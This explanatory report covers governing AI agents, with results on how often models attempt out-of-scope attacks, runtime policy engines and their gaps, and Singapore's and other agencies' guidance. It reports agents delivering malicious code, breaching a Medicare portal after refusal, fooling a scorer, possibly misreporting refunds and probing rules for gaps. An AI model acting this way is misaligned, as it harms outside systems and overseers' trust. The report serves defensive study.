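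The conduct score also depends on the obstacles in the test. In November, Järviniemi and colleagues published results for eight models on the same kind of scenario, along with the main explanation each model produced when it didn't complete an attack.

| Model | Runs with an attempt to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not proceeding |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
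| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5's seems much less reassuring. If practical obstacles stopped it, the result might be different with a more weakly protected target or a more capable successor. GPT-5.5's stated reasons justify testing it against easier targets, but they don't prove it would attack them, because a model's stated reasons aren't always its real ones.

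Agents can also recognise a test. AISI reported in April that an agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the organisation by name and worked out who one of its operators was. Recognising a test can distort an agent's score, because the agent may attack more freely than it would in real life if it thinks its targets are imaginary, or behave better if it suspects that its conduct is being tested.

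In 89% of runs, Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, so its score may be too high. However, in July Mythos 5 also called its targets simulated when they were real. An agent's belief that nobody will be hurt is therefore a weak excuse, since the agent may also hold it outside a simulation. The newer Claude models scored close to zero, but their scores may be too low. They were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that their conduct was being tested, and Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement is real.

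### The same agent against weak and hardened copies

A test could measure both sides by giving the same agent the same task on two copies of a system. The furniture shop, for example, could make two copies of its customer database and fill them with invented customers. On the weak copy, the agent's login can change or delete anything. On the hardened copy, the login can only edit addresses, and staff receive an alert when the database refuses a command. The shop would assign runs to the copies at random and test both vague and explicit instructions on each. With 1,000 runs in each cell, the results might look like these invented numbers.

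| Instructions | Weak copy | Hardened copy |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 80 runs with an out-of-scope attempt, 60 with a breach | 120 runs with an attempt, 6 with a breach |
| Explicit | 10 runs with an attempt, 8 with a breach | 15 runs with an attempt, 1 with a breach |

In this example, the agent makes more attempts on the hardened copy because it meets more obstacles and looks for ways around them. An assessor who counted only attempts would conclude that hardening made things worse, although it prevented 90% of the breaches under vague instructions. Attempts might just as easily fall if the agent gave up when refused. An assessor would need to test more than one version of the system to find out which happens.

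The test should include a second system that the task doesn't require, since an agent that fails on a secure system may move to another, as in the Medicare case. Staff should respond to alerts as they normally would, and afterwards try to restore whatever the agent damaged. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the attempt rate from 8% to 4%, the shop would need about 550 runs in each of the four cells, or 2,200 in total, compared with 122 in AISI's July study.

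### Published tests that come close

In July 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran an early test of a product together with its agent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) explains that CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and at first thought an attacker couldn't use them. When its testers combined the flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent, the combined attack worked about half the time. Testers running only a conventional security test might have dismissed the flaws as harmless. But CAISI tested a single product and didn't compare it with a hardened version.

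AISI has come closer to varying both the agents and the security of the systems by testing several models on networks with different defences. In April 2026 it tested Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended network, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. In December it published results for Zero Energy, a network with stronger controls and no deliberately planted way in. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber security agency, helped review the design. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. With so few runs, 12 successes out of 12 are still compatible with a true success rate of about 76%.

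The same defences stopped one model every time and never stopped the other two. A system owner therefore can't assume that defences that stopped last year's agents will stop newer ones. The two networks differed in more than their security controls, so comparing their results can't isolate the effect of the stronger controls.

Zero Energy also measured ability, because AISI had told the agents to break in. In the expected-breach model, its results help estimate the chance that an attempt succeeds, while the September test helps estimate how often an agent makes one. Multiplying Astra's 29.2% in the September test by its perfect score on Zero Energy would be a mistake, because the September attempts were against open-source projects, not a company network.

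Even as a test of defences, Zero Energy favoured the agents. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that no staff or AI system responded to intrusions, and that a configuration error gave the agents more access at the start than AISI had intended. The NCSC's Peter Haigh cautioned that the results don't show that a model could evade a capable security team, but he also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

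Results on real software and hardware are less one-sided. The testing contractor Irregular grades its targets from Easy to Elite. According to its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra did better than Sol on Easy, Medium and Hard targets, but most of the Medium and Hard targets remained unsolved and neither model solved an Elite one. Irregular used different targets at each level, so it didn't measure how much it would help to harden any one target.

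AISI plans to strengthen the isolation in the next version of Zero Energy and to start agents both outside and inside the network. Comparing the two starting points would show how much the outer defences contribute. Running the same agents with and without a security team responding would help address Haigh's caution. Cost needn't prevent larger tests. Successful GPT-6.2 Astra runs had a median cost of $168, and 2,200 runs at that price would cost about $370,000. Some tests would cost less per run, because changing a customer's address takes much less computing than a 15-hour break-in.

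## Rules that judge a sequence of actions across several systems

The sentence that AISI added to GPT-6 Astra's instructions made attacks much rarer, but nothing outside the agent enforced it. Access control does enforce its rules, but it usually checks one request at a time, so it can miss harm from a series of permitted steps.

Suppose a consultancy works for two rival manufacturers, Alder and Birch. Its agent prepares Alder's reports, so it may read Alder's confidential files. It also arranges Birch's meetings, so it may write to Birch's team. But it may not write to Birch's team after reading Alder's files, since the message could contain Alder's prices. The file store checks only whether the agent may open the file, and the messaging system checks only whether it may send the message. Neither system has a record of what the agent did in the other.

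Least privilege would help here. The consultancy could use a separate agent for each client, which is probably the better answer if it has only two clients. But an assistant that serves the whole office needs access to many clients' files, and separate agents can still pass information to each other.

### A policy as a function of the path

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose rules that take account of an agent's path, which is the ordered record of the steps it has taken on a task. They define a policy as a function with four inputs and one output:

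*π(A, P, s, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1*

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent's identity, with details such as its purpose, owner and risk class | The consultancy's office assistant |
| P | The path so far, including each step's type, input and output | The agent has read Alder's file |
| s | The proposed next action: its type and input, but not its output, which doesn't exist yet | Send this text to Birch's team |
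| Σ | A record shared across all the organisation's agents, such as which of them has opened which client's data | This agent has opened Alder's data |
| Output | The probability that the action would violate this policy | 1, a certain violation |

The same inputs must always produce the same output. Otherwise, an auditor who repeated the calculation later couldn't confirm why the agent had been allowed to act.

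The evaluation happens before the action. When the agent proposes a step, a policy engine, which is software between the agent and its tools, holds the request and calculates a score under each policy. It then combines the scores into the probability that the action violates at least one policy:

*combined score = 1 − (1 − π₁) × (1 − π₂) × … × (1 − πₙ)*

Two policies that score 0.2 and 0.5 give a combined score of 0.6. The engine compares the combined score with thresholds the organisation has chosen, then lets the action through, pauses it (perhaps to ask a person), or blocks it and ends the task. If the action goes ahead, the engine updates its records. Most rules need only a few stored values, such as the highest sensitivity of any data the agent has opened, so the engine doesn't have to reread thousands of steps.

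Kaptein and colleagues show that ordinary access control is a special case of this function. Access control uses only the agent's identity and the type of action, and it always outputs 0 or 1. An instruction in a prompt isn't a policy in this sense, because it makes some actions less likely but can't block them.

### The two clients, step by step

The rule for Alder and Birch is what Kaptein and colleagues call an information barrier. It outputs 1 if the agent has opened data from one side of the barrier and the proposed action involves the other side.

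| Proposed action | Ordinary access control | Path rule |
|---|---|---|
| Send Birch's team a meeting time | Allow | Score 0, allow: the agent has opened no client data |
| Read Alder's pricing file | Allow | Score 0, allow; the engine then records that the agent has opened Alder's data |
| Read a public market report | Allow | Score 0, allow: the action doesn't involve Birch |
| Send Birch's team a summary | Allow | Score 1, block: the agent has opened Alder's data and the action involves Birch |

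Access control treats the two messages identically, while the path rule blocks only the later one. The path rule doesn't check the message's contents, so it would also have blocked a harmless message changing a meeting time. It would have allowed the summary if nobody had labelled the pricing file as Alder's.

An agent's long-term memory creates another problem. Kaptein and colleagues describe a version in which the shared record keeps these labels for each active task. An agent could read Alder's file on Monday, then write to Birch's team on Tuesday as part of a new task that doesn't carry the label. To prevent that, the engine would have to keep the label for as long as the agent could recall the file.

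The agent could also ask a second agent to write the message. The engine would then have to apply Alder's label to the second agent, and Kaptein and colleagues do not settle exactly what information should pass between the two agents. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents FORGE, a system that tracks such dependencies from one agent to another.

### What the connected systems have to supply

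*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) gives the connected systems a larger part in enforcement. It divides an organisation's security into five layers, called planes. The reasoning plane makes each decision, and the other four carry it out with tools that most large organisations already have.

| Plane | What it does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
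| Reasoning | Judges the action against the agent's plan, the session's history and the chain of people and agents who delegated the task | A report from each of the other planes on whether it did its part |
| Identity | Issues a short-lived login with reduced permissions | A receiving system that accepts the login and enforces its limits |
| Data | Limits which records the agent can retrieve, and can mask fields | Labels for whose data it is and how sensitive it is, and a way to undo changes |
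| Network | Controls which services the agent can contact, and how often | A connection that the deployer can restrict |
| Endpoint | Checks the machine on which the action runs | Evidence of how that machine is set up |

The reasoning plane starts a signed record of each decision, and the other planes add their actions to it. Tallam's example of a rule that needs this history is similar to the consultancy's: an agent that has retrieved customer A's records may not retrieve customer B's in the same session.

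In another of Tallam's examples, an agent reads a finance document and immediately loses the ability to write to outside recipients for the rest of the session. At the consultancy, opening Alder's file would switch the agent to a login that can't write to Birch's team. The messaging system itself would then block the message. This is stronger than a single checkpoint, but only if the old login stops working and the agent can't do what PocketOS's agent did and find another.

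The consultancy can arrange all of this for its own systems. A supplier might agree to accept short-lived logins, but an unrelated website won't label its data for someone else's agent. The deployer can still write a rule that depends only on what its own agent sees. For example, OpenAI could have required its research agent to stop and ask a person after a website refused it non-public data. That rule would probably have prevented the Medicare breach, since the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare had already refused the agent such data.

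Whether an action can be undone also depends on the receiving system. Tallam wants each change to come with a matching action that reverses it, such as restoring a cancelled meeting. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be reversed, so the policy has to authorise them explicitly beforehand.

### How much evidence there is

Kaptein and colleagues offer definitions and arguments but no experiments. They describe a product from Kyvvu, a company to which at least two of them belong, but report no results from it. Its scores indicate how serious a concern is and aren't yet measured probabilities. Calibrating them would require many records of agents' runs in which people had marked the real violations, and not enough of these exist. The consultancy's barrier rule doesn't have this problem, because its output is always 0 or 1.

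Their measure of an organisation's total risk can also miss data leaks. They add up each task's score at its final step and keep the expected total within a budget. But under their rule against data leaks, only a step that sends data outside the organisation scores above zero. If the engine lets an agent email out a moderately sensitive file and the agent then saves a note, the task ends with a score of zero, and the total leaves out the leak. Using each task's highest score would at least include it.

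Tallam built a prototype of the part that makes decisions, but simulated the agent and the other four planes. Across 5,000 random chains of delegation, the prototype always calculated the authority the definition requires, and it rejected all 5,000 attempts to pass on more authority than the delegator had. These tests are a good check that the code matches the design, but they give little evidence of how many real attacks the rules would stop. Tallam argues for the design's main guarantees without formally proving them, and invites others to test a full system with a live agent.

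The best experimental evidence comes from *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a working policy engine developed mainly at Google. A language model writes a new policy for each task, using only the user's request and the tools' documentation, so text that the agent reads later can't alter the rules. If a user asks the agent to refund whoever sent money last week, the policy makes the agent list the transactions first. It then allows a payment only if the recipient is a sender on that list and the amount also appears there.

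Tiffany and colleagues tested the engine on two sets of agent tasks, AgentDojo and Toolathlon. They checked whether an attacker who fully controlled the agent could achieve an attack through any sequence of actions that each policy permitted. The policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks on AgentDojo and 62–85% on Toolathlon, where a simple list of permitted tools ruled out about half as many. These results depend on the tools working as documented and on every action going through the engine. None of these three projects has yet shown how its rules perform in an organisation's everyday work.

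### Gaps in the record

A path rule depends on a complete and accurate record of the agent's steps. If an agent writes a script that reads Alder's file and emails Birch's team, the engine may receive only a single step, "run this script". Kaptein and colleagues suggest running such code in a sandbox that reports each operation to the engine separately, or limiting the agent's ability to run code. They accept that an agent may otherwise bypass the engine altogether.

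A deployer that rents an agent from another company may receive only logs after the fact, so it can detect a violation but not prevent it. Even an engine that monitors every action can have slightly outdated information. Kyvvu's shared record, for example, takes time to update across agents, so the engine may miss a violation when many agents act at once.

Somebody could also tamper with the logs. Tallam links the records so that deleting one breaks the chain. In 2,000 trials, this caught 88.2% of deletions. It missed deletions of the last record, which left no visible break. Regularly saving proof of the latest record raised the figure to 100%. These methods protect existing records but don't help with an action that nobody recorded. If a record is missing, the cautious response is to assume that the agent opened Alder's file. This would prevent some leaks but also block more harmless messages.

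### False alarms and delay

Each additional rule can cause more false alarms. Ten rules that each give an action a score of 5% produce a combined score of about 40%. The formula treats the rules as independent, so 40% probably overstates the risk if all ten respond to the same external email. Kaptein and colleagues recommend first running a new rule without enforcing it, to see what it would have blocked.

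Sapien's results suggest that false alarms needn't make an agent useless. Agents' task completion rates were no more than a few percentage points lower with the policies in force than without them. When the engine refuses an action, it notifies the agent and lets it try again, so not every refusal has to go to a person. But a persistent agent could use those refusals to work out what the engine will accept.

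Tallam's prototype took about 5 to 15 microseconds to calculate each decision, while an agent's action typically takes between a tenth of a second and several seconds. Carrying out the decision is slower. Tallam estimates that issuing a login takes tens of milliseconds and that classifying data in detail could take seconds. Waiting for a person to respond could take all night. Both designs stop the agent by default when a necessary check is unavailable, so a fault in the policy engine could halt a company's payments.

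### Agents that look for another route

Kaptein and colleagues assume that an agent won't study the rules and plan its path around them. In March 2026, they considered this assumption reasonable for existing agents, though fragile. Four months later, OpenAI's agents were looking for ways to fool an automated scorer. Anyone designing such rules now should assume, as Tiffany and colleagues do, that an agent may look for gaps in them.

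Tallam proposes attaching a rule to the effect of an action instead of its name. If a company requires approval for external emails, an agent could still send the same information without approval by putting it in a meeting invitation to an outsider. A rule covering any action that sends information outside the company would catch both. This works only if someone has correctly listed what each tool can do. PocketOS's founder thought his token only managed web addresses, so he would have listed it incorrectly.

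### Whether to fix the workflow in code

Data Protection Report, a legal blog, argued in April 2026 that developers shouldn't leave so many decisions to the agent. It recommended defining workflows in advance and using ordinary code to control which tools an agent can use. A model's output varies, so a system that lets the model choose its tools will eventually use one in a way nobody intended.

*Blueprint First, Model Second* (2025) provides some evidence for this view. It reports 96.0% fewer violations of task constraints when source code set the order of the steps and the model only did the work within them. A fixed workflow is also easier to inspect. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes how software can extract a map of the possible steps from the source code. The consultancy could use such a map to find a route from Alder's files to Birch's inbox before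 running the workflow.

However, *Knowledge Activation* (2026) describes fixed workflows as a lot of work to write, specific to one task and likely to break when the systems around them change. *Engineering Robustness into Personal Agents with the AI Workflow Store* (2026) proposes a shared library of vetted workflows so that many users benefit from the work of writing each one. This assumes that enough tasks are similar, which is still a hypothesis. Tiffany and colleagues point out that sending money is right when the user asks for a refund but theft when the user asks for an inbox summary. A fixed rule for a general-purpose assistant has to allow payments in both cases or in neither.

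Even *Blueprint First, Model Second* concedes that general-purpose agents are better for open-ended tasks. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) warns that harmful material can still pass between the steps of a fixed workflow, so these workflows may also need rules about where data can go.

The choice therefore depends mostly on the task. The furniture shop knows every step in changing a delivery address, so it has little reason to let an agent choose the steps. Someone researching medical spending can't list every useful website in advance, so a path rule is more valuable there. The deployer can also combine the two by letting the agent decide how to do the research while ordinary code controls the few actions that would be hard to undo, such as making a payment.

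## Singapore's framework: limiting access and dividing duties between teams

Before a company writes rules for an agent's steps, it has to decide whether the task suits an agent, what the agent may reach and who will be responsible for it. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) guides those decisions. Singapore's telecoms and media regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), wrote it for any organisation that deploys agents, including those that buy them from a supplier.

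Singapore launched the framework in January 2026. Version 1.5, the latest edition, came out in May after more than 60 companies commented. IMDA added two risk factors, the use of outside suppliers' agents and the complexity of the whole system. It also added advice on when to rely on software controls instead of written instructions, how to review changes to an agent, and how to check that human reviewers are still paying attention. Much of the extra length is case studies, and a June update added one from the drug company MSD.

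The framework has four parts. The first covers assessing a proposed use and limiting the agent's access in advance. The second covers making people accountable and deciding which actions need a person's approval. The third covers technical controls, tests before launch and monitoring afterwards. The fourth concerns users, who need to know what the agent can do, whom to contact if it malfunctions, and how to do the work themselves if it stops.

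### Assessing a proposed use

Suppose the furniture shop wants an agent to handle refunds. The agent would read a customer's complaint, look up the order, apply the shop's refund policy and send the money through a payment provider. IMDA treats risk as a combination of impact and likelihood, and lists five factors for each.

| | Factor | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | How much error the work tolerates | Little, because mistakes cost money |
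| Impact | Access to sensitive data | Names, addresses and orders |
| Impact | Access to external systems | It could send customer data to the payment provider or overload it with requests |
| Impact | Scope of actions | It has to move money, but only in one way |
| Impact | Reversibility | The shop may never recover a mistaken refund |
| Likelihood | Autonomy | Low if the agent follows a written procedure |
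| Likelihood | Task complexity | Moderate, because complaints don't always fit the policy |
| Likelihood | Exposure to external systems | High, because anyone can write a complaint |
| Likelihood | Agent from an outside supplier | Higher if the shop can't see how the agent works |
| Likelihood | System complexity | Low with a single agent |

IMDA gives no scores or cut-offs. Each organisation decides whether the remaining risk is tolerable, so two organisations could assess the same agent and reach opposite decisions. IMDA's risk factors are more useful for redesigning the agent than for making that decision, because most of them concern something the organisation can change.

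Dayos, a software company in one of the case studies, made its own risk scale for an agent that handles IT requests. The company scored each type of request by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review it. The agent completes the lowest-risk 60% itself, needs an engineer's approval for the next 30%, and doesn't handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes.

The sorting is sensible, but Dayos puts password resets and access requests in the lowest tier because it considers them fully reversible. If the agent resets a password for an impostor who then reads confidential files, Dayos can cancel the new password but can't undo the disclosure. An assessor should therefore ask whether the company can reverse an action's consequences as well as the action itself.

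### Limits on access

Based on these factors, IMDA recommends giving the agent least-privilege access to tools and data, having it follow written procedures instead of planning freely, and keeping a way to take it offline. IMDA prefers software-enforced limits over instructions in a prompt, such as the eleven warnings that Replit's customer gave the agent without effect.

The refund agent needs to read orders and request refunds, but not to see card numbers, edit orders or pay anyone new. The payment system should accept a refund only to the original payment method and only up to the amount the customer paid. Then even an agent that followed malicious instructions in a complaint couldn't send money to a stranger's account.

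Terminal 3, a data privacy company, applies similar limits to an agent that runs its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues an authorisation that lists which employee records the agent can use and sets the most it can transfer. Secure hardware blocks any action outside the authorisation and holds the salaries and bank details, so the agent never sees them. This is strong protection against leaks and very large payments, but it wouldn't necessarily stop the agent from accepting a false expense claim that falls within the limits.

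IMDA also wants each agent to have its own identity, tied to a responsible person or department and listed in a central register. As a rule of thumb, people shouldn't give an agent more access than they have themselves. This rule isn't strict enough on its own. A finance director can probably reach every account the shop has, and the refund agent needs much less access than that.

Another case study fits poorly with this advice. Stability Solutions, which makes software for verifying data, runs 26 internal agents and gives them access to as much company information as possible so that they can coordinate teams. These agents also choose what a separate agent that talks to outsiders may know. The company therefore relies partly on the internal agents' judgement to protect its secrets, although employees also vet outsiders' messages before the separate agent receives them.

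### Who does what

IMDA gives an adaptable example of how an organisation can divide the work between four internal groups. It also suggests what to require from outside suppliers.

| Who | Duties in the framework | At the furniture shop |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-makers | Set goals, permitted uses, limits on data access and the process for escalating problems | The finance director permits the agent and sets its spending limits |
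| Product teams | Design, build, test and monitor the agent, and teach people to use it | The online sales manager runs the tests and checks the monitoring |
| Cybersecurity teams | Set baseline protections, model threats, test attacks and respond to incidents | The IT manager controls the agent's login |
| Users | Complete training, follow the rules and report problems | Customer service staff approve larger refunds |
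| Outside suppliers | Agree terms on security, performance and data protection, disclose how they handle data, and provide logs and narrow logins | The agent's supplier gives notice before changing the model, and the payment provider enforces the limits |

PwC's Singapore firm, for example, divides the duties for an agent that drafts internal reports. One person is accountable for the agent's overall use, a technology risk team advises on access and connected data, another team builds and monitors the agent, and specialists approve its drafts. This arrangement would have been useful to Drift's customers because someone responsible for risk considers a product's connections as well as the product itself.

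Product teams monitor the agent and cybersecurity teams respond to incidents, but IMDA doesn't specify who can stop the agent without asking anyone, so a company should decide that itself. At the shop, the IT manager and whoever is on call at the weekend should both have that authority. Receiving an alert isn't enough, since OpenAI's staff saw the warning in June and let the test continue.

### Where a connected system's owner appears

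IMDA lists disruption to connected systems as one of its five types of harm. But the owner of such a system has a role in the framework only if it belongs to the deployer's organisation or supplies that organisation with something. IMDA's chart of the organisations involved includes companies that provide tools, so it covers the payment provider but not a website that the agent merely visits.

The likelihood factor for external systems covers who maintains them, because material from an untrusted source could hijack the agent, but not how easily the agent could break into them. An assessment of OpenAI's medical research agent would have flagged its access to the open web but not the weakness of the Medicare portal. IMDA also advises deployers to give users a contact for reporting a malfunctioning agent, but doesn't advise doing the same for outsiders such as Services Australia.

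An agent can harm outsiders even when no system fails. AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) reports an example from IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, in which an agent handling an online sale gave a buyer the seller's home address and arranged a visit without the seller's knowledge.

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) published companion guidance in June, after a public consultation in late 2025. CSA's *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) is for "system owners", which here means the agent's owners, such as the furniture shop but not its payment provider. The guidance adds to CSA's 2024 guidelines on securing AI and gives examples including coding assistants, client onboarding and fraud detection. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *CSA Releases Addendum on Securing Agentic AI*, it keeps the earlier principle of starting with a risk assessment, which for agents should include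 their level of autonomy.

CSA recommends mapping an agent's workflow to find where an attacker could get in. IMDA describes one way to do this, taint tracing, which follows untrusted data through the system. In the refund workflow, the agent reads the customer's complaint, chooses an amount and sends it to the payment provider. The map shows that untrusted text can influence a payment. The shop can limit that influence by having ordinary software take the maximum refund from the order record.

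Singapore mostly deals with the security of connected systems through other policies. After the Medicare breach, Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, told parliament that long-standing work on data protection and cybersecurity also helps protect the systems agents interact with (Tan, 2026, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*). That work does help, but nobody has to assess a particular agent and a particular system together.

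AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) reports that the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the central bank, is working with financial institutions and AI firms on a system to verify an agent's identity and authority before a transaction goes through. The system would stop an agent that has no authority to issue refunds, but it might not catch an authorised agent that refunds the wrong customer.

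### Approving, testing and monitoring refunds

IMDA suggests requiring approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and counts payments as irreversible. Read strictly, this would require a person to approve every refund. But elsewhere IMDA describes agents that need approval only for payments above a set amount.

Suppose the shop handles 200 refunds a day and a proper check takes two minutes. Checking them all would take 6 hours and 40 minutes, which is most of the time the agent was meant to save. If only 30 refunds exceed $100, checking those takes an hour. But the agent could split a $300 refund into three parts, perhaps because a customer suggested it, so the $100 limit should apply to the total for each order.

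The shop should also cap the daily total of small refunds. If the other 170 refunds average $20, they normally come to $3,400, and a cap of $5,000 leaves room for a busy day. The cap limits what the shop can lose on these refunds in a day if the agent issues ones it shouldn't and nobody notices. It works only if the payment system, or separate software that the agent can't change, enforces it.

Before launch, IMDA recommends testing whether the agent completes the task, follows policy, uses its tools correctly and copes with errors. Testers should repeat the tests with varied data and examine every step as well as the result. For refunds, useful cases include:

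- a complaint that contains hidden instructions
- an order that the shop has already refunded
- a payment system that issues the refund but is slow to confirm it, which might lead the agent to pay twice
- a customer who asks for more than they paid.

The testers should check the payment records, because the agent might report one refund after issuing two. They should also use the agent's login to request a forbidden refund directly, which tests the payment system's limits even if the agent never tries to exceed them. IMDA recommends this kind of check in its case study of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant. Together, the two tests come close to a joint assessment of the systems on which the shop has permission to run them.

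In one of two case studies of such tests, the AI consultancy Knovel tested whether an agent at the property company City Developments Limited would reveal information to staff without the right access. Knovel's testers used seven accounts across four areas of the business and compared the answers with those that authorised users received. IMDA's summary describes the method but does not give the number of leaks.

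The other was a joint trial by Google and the Singapore government of agents that operate a computer through its screen. An agent that filled in applications for social assistance often included personal details that the form didn't need. In another trial, an agent sometimes followed instructions to visit arbitrary web addresses.

After launch, the shop could start with refunds under $20 and raise the limit as results come in. IMDA recommends alerts for unauthorised attempts and repeated requests, logs that nobody can delete, and pausing the agent after a serious alert until someone has reviewed it. The shop should review the agent again whenever it switches to a new model, because the earlier tests were run with the old one.

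### Reviewers who tire or lack information

IMDA acknowledges that people who approve many requests tire of them and come to trust a system that is usually right. It suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's action and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate may mean that reviewers are approving requests without reading them.

A low rejection rate may also mean that the agent makes few mistakes. Suppose 1% of the refunds that reach a careful reviewer are wrong, and she catches nine in ten of them. At 30 requests a day, she would reject nothing in about a quarter of five-day weeks, and her record for those weeks would look the same as that of a colleague who approves everything. Response times help a little, since nobody can check an order in two seconds, but a reviewer who takes longer may just have been doing something else.

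The shop could get a clearer answer by adding requests it knows are wrong and setting the payment system to refuse them whatever the reviewer decides. Of 20 such requests, the careful reviewer should catch about 18 and the careless one none.

Even an attentive reviewer can lack the information to decide. IMDA advises keeping requests short and including a risk or confidence score. The refund agent might write that a chair arrived broken, that the policy covers the damage, and that it is 96% confident. If the shop already refunded the same chair last week, the reviewer can't tell from this request. If the agent missed the earlier refund, its confidence score will be wrong too. The approval screen should show the payment and any previous refunds directly from the payment system, instead of relying on the agent's summary.

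Tencent's coding assistant, CodeBuddy, explains complicated commands in plain language before asking for approval. In IMDA's example, it describes a database backup as a read-only operation that won't change the original database. This is true of the database, but the explanation omits that a second backup on the same day would overwrite the first. A developer might notice this in the command itself, but someone who needs the explanation probably wouldn't. IMDA does recommend that reviewers have enough expertise to evaluate what the agent did.

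The most promising response is to ask people for approval less often. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, found that constant requests burdened the developers who used its coding agents, so it let developers run the agents in sandboxes, where some commands no longer need approval. Those commands then rely on the sandbox's security instead of a person's attention, which is worthwhile if someone has tested the sandbox.

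When no reviewer is available, IMDA recommends refusing the action by default, which is safer than the automatic reply that GPT-6 Astra received in the British test.

### Systems the deployer can't inspect

IMDA advises deployers to ask opaque suppliers for disclosures, logs and security features. If a supplier refuses, the deployer should look for another one, build its own agent or give the agent less to do. A large bank may be able to make a supplier comply, but a furniture shop will usually have to accept the standard terms, so its realistic choice is often between limiting the agent and not using it.

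A contract also records only what a supplier has promised. Drift's customers could have asked for excellent terms and still not known that an intruder was in Salesloft's GitHub account.

By default, MSD confines agents that come with outside software to that software, so they can't act across MSD's other systems. This limit doesn't depend on the supplier's honesty. It would have prevented the theft of Salesforce records through Drift, but it would also have stopped Drift's chatbot from adding enquiries to Salesforce.

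The refund agent couldn't work under that rule because it needs the payment provider. The shop can use the provider's test mode, if there is one, but can't examine the provider's servers. The shop could keep only a few days' worth of refunds in the account that funds them, as long as that account can't draw on other money. That would cap the loss even if the provider's own limits failed.

### What is voluntary and what anyone has measured

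The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. At the launch, digital development minister Josephine Teo said it was "too early" to decide how to assign liability for the agent itself, though consumer protection law still applies, according to The Business Times' *Singapore unveils new framework to rein in risks of autonomous AI agents*. A customer who doesn't receive a refund therefore has a claim whether a person or an agent made the error. In October, Tan Kiat How said the government was reviewing how to strengthen its existing rules for agents.

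IMDA doesn't report how many organisations follow the framework or whether they have fewer incidents. The case studies mostly describe controls, and the results they quantify are mainly savings of time or money. Dayos cut its software costs by $121,000 a year, and Cyber Sierra, a compliance software company, reduced a task of more than 100 hours to 15 minutes. IMDA invited organisations to submit their experiences, and a company whose agent had caused serious harm would be less likely to volunteer. The case studies are good evidence that companies can put these controls in place, but weak evidence of how much harm the controls prevent.

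IMDA has since made testing easier to arrange. In October it released a starter kit for testing agents, and a foundation that promotes AI testing accredited its first five firms, as AsiaOne reported. If those firms recorded out-of-scope attempts and losses the same way before and after a client adopted the controls, IMDA could begin to estimate the controls' effect.

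## Security agencies' guidance on adopting agents

Singapore's framework lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept from an agent. Security agencies from five other countries are stricter and recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. *Strong Governance Is Not Optional* (Wright, 2026) dates their joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, to 1 May 2026 and describes it as their first coordinated guidance on agents.

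The Australian Signals Directorate wrote the guidance through its Australian Cyber Security Centre. The other signatories are the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency in the United States, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and the national cyber security centres of New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

The agencies cover attacks on agents and weaknesses inside them, harm from agents' own behaviour, and risks that arise from components, integrations and later uses. They treat these as part of ordinary cyber security. An appendix lists what an organisation should have in place before it adopts any agent, including strong login checks, credentials that expire when a job ends and a tested plan for incidents. The list is close to a security readiness check, but it covers only the organisation's own systems. The agencies wrote for those who design,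 develop, deploy and operate agents, which leaves out the owners of websites that agents only visit.

### Five kinds of risk

| Risk | What goes wrong | An example from the agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than it needs, or someone steals its identity | A calendar assistant can read everyone's meetings |
| Design and configuration | The organisation sets permissions badly or checks them only once | A support agent keeps using an old permission after an attacker takes over one of its tools |
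| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in an unintended way, or obeys an attacker | An agent told to keep a system running turns off security updates to avoid restarts |
| Structural | A fault spreads between connected agents and tools | Agents hand unclear tasks back and forth until resources run short, then accept one another's invented results |
| Accountability | Nobody can tell which step caused an error | Several agents contribute to a wrong payment, and their separate logs don't show which one caused it |

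Only the behaviour category is mainly about agent conduct. In the support agent's case, the company added an outside scheduling tool without reviewing its access. The system checked the agent's permissions only at startup, so an attacker who took over the tool could reach account management functions. Poor separation between agents then let the attacker reach billing and refunds. Checking permissions on each request would have helped, though better behaviour by the agent might not have.

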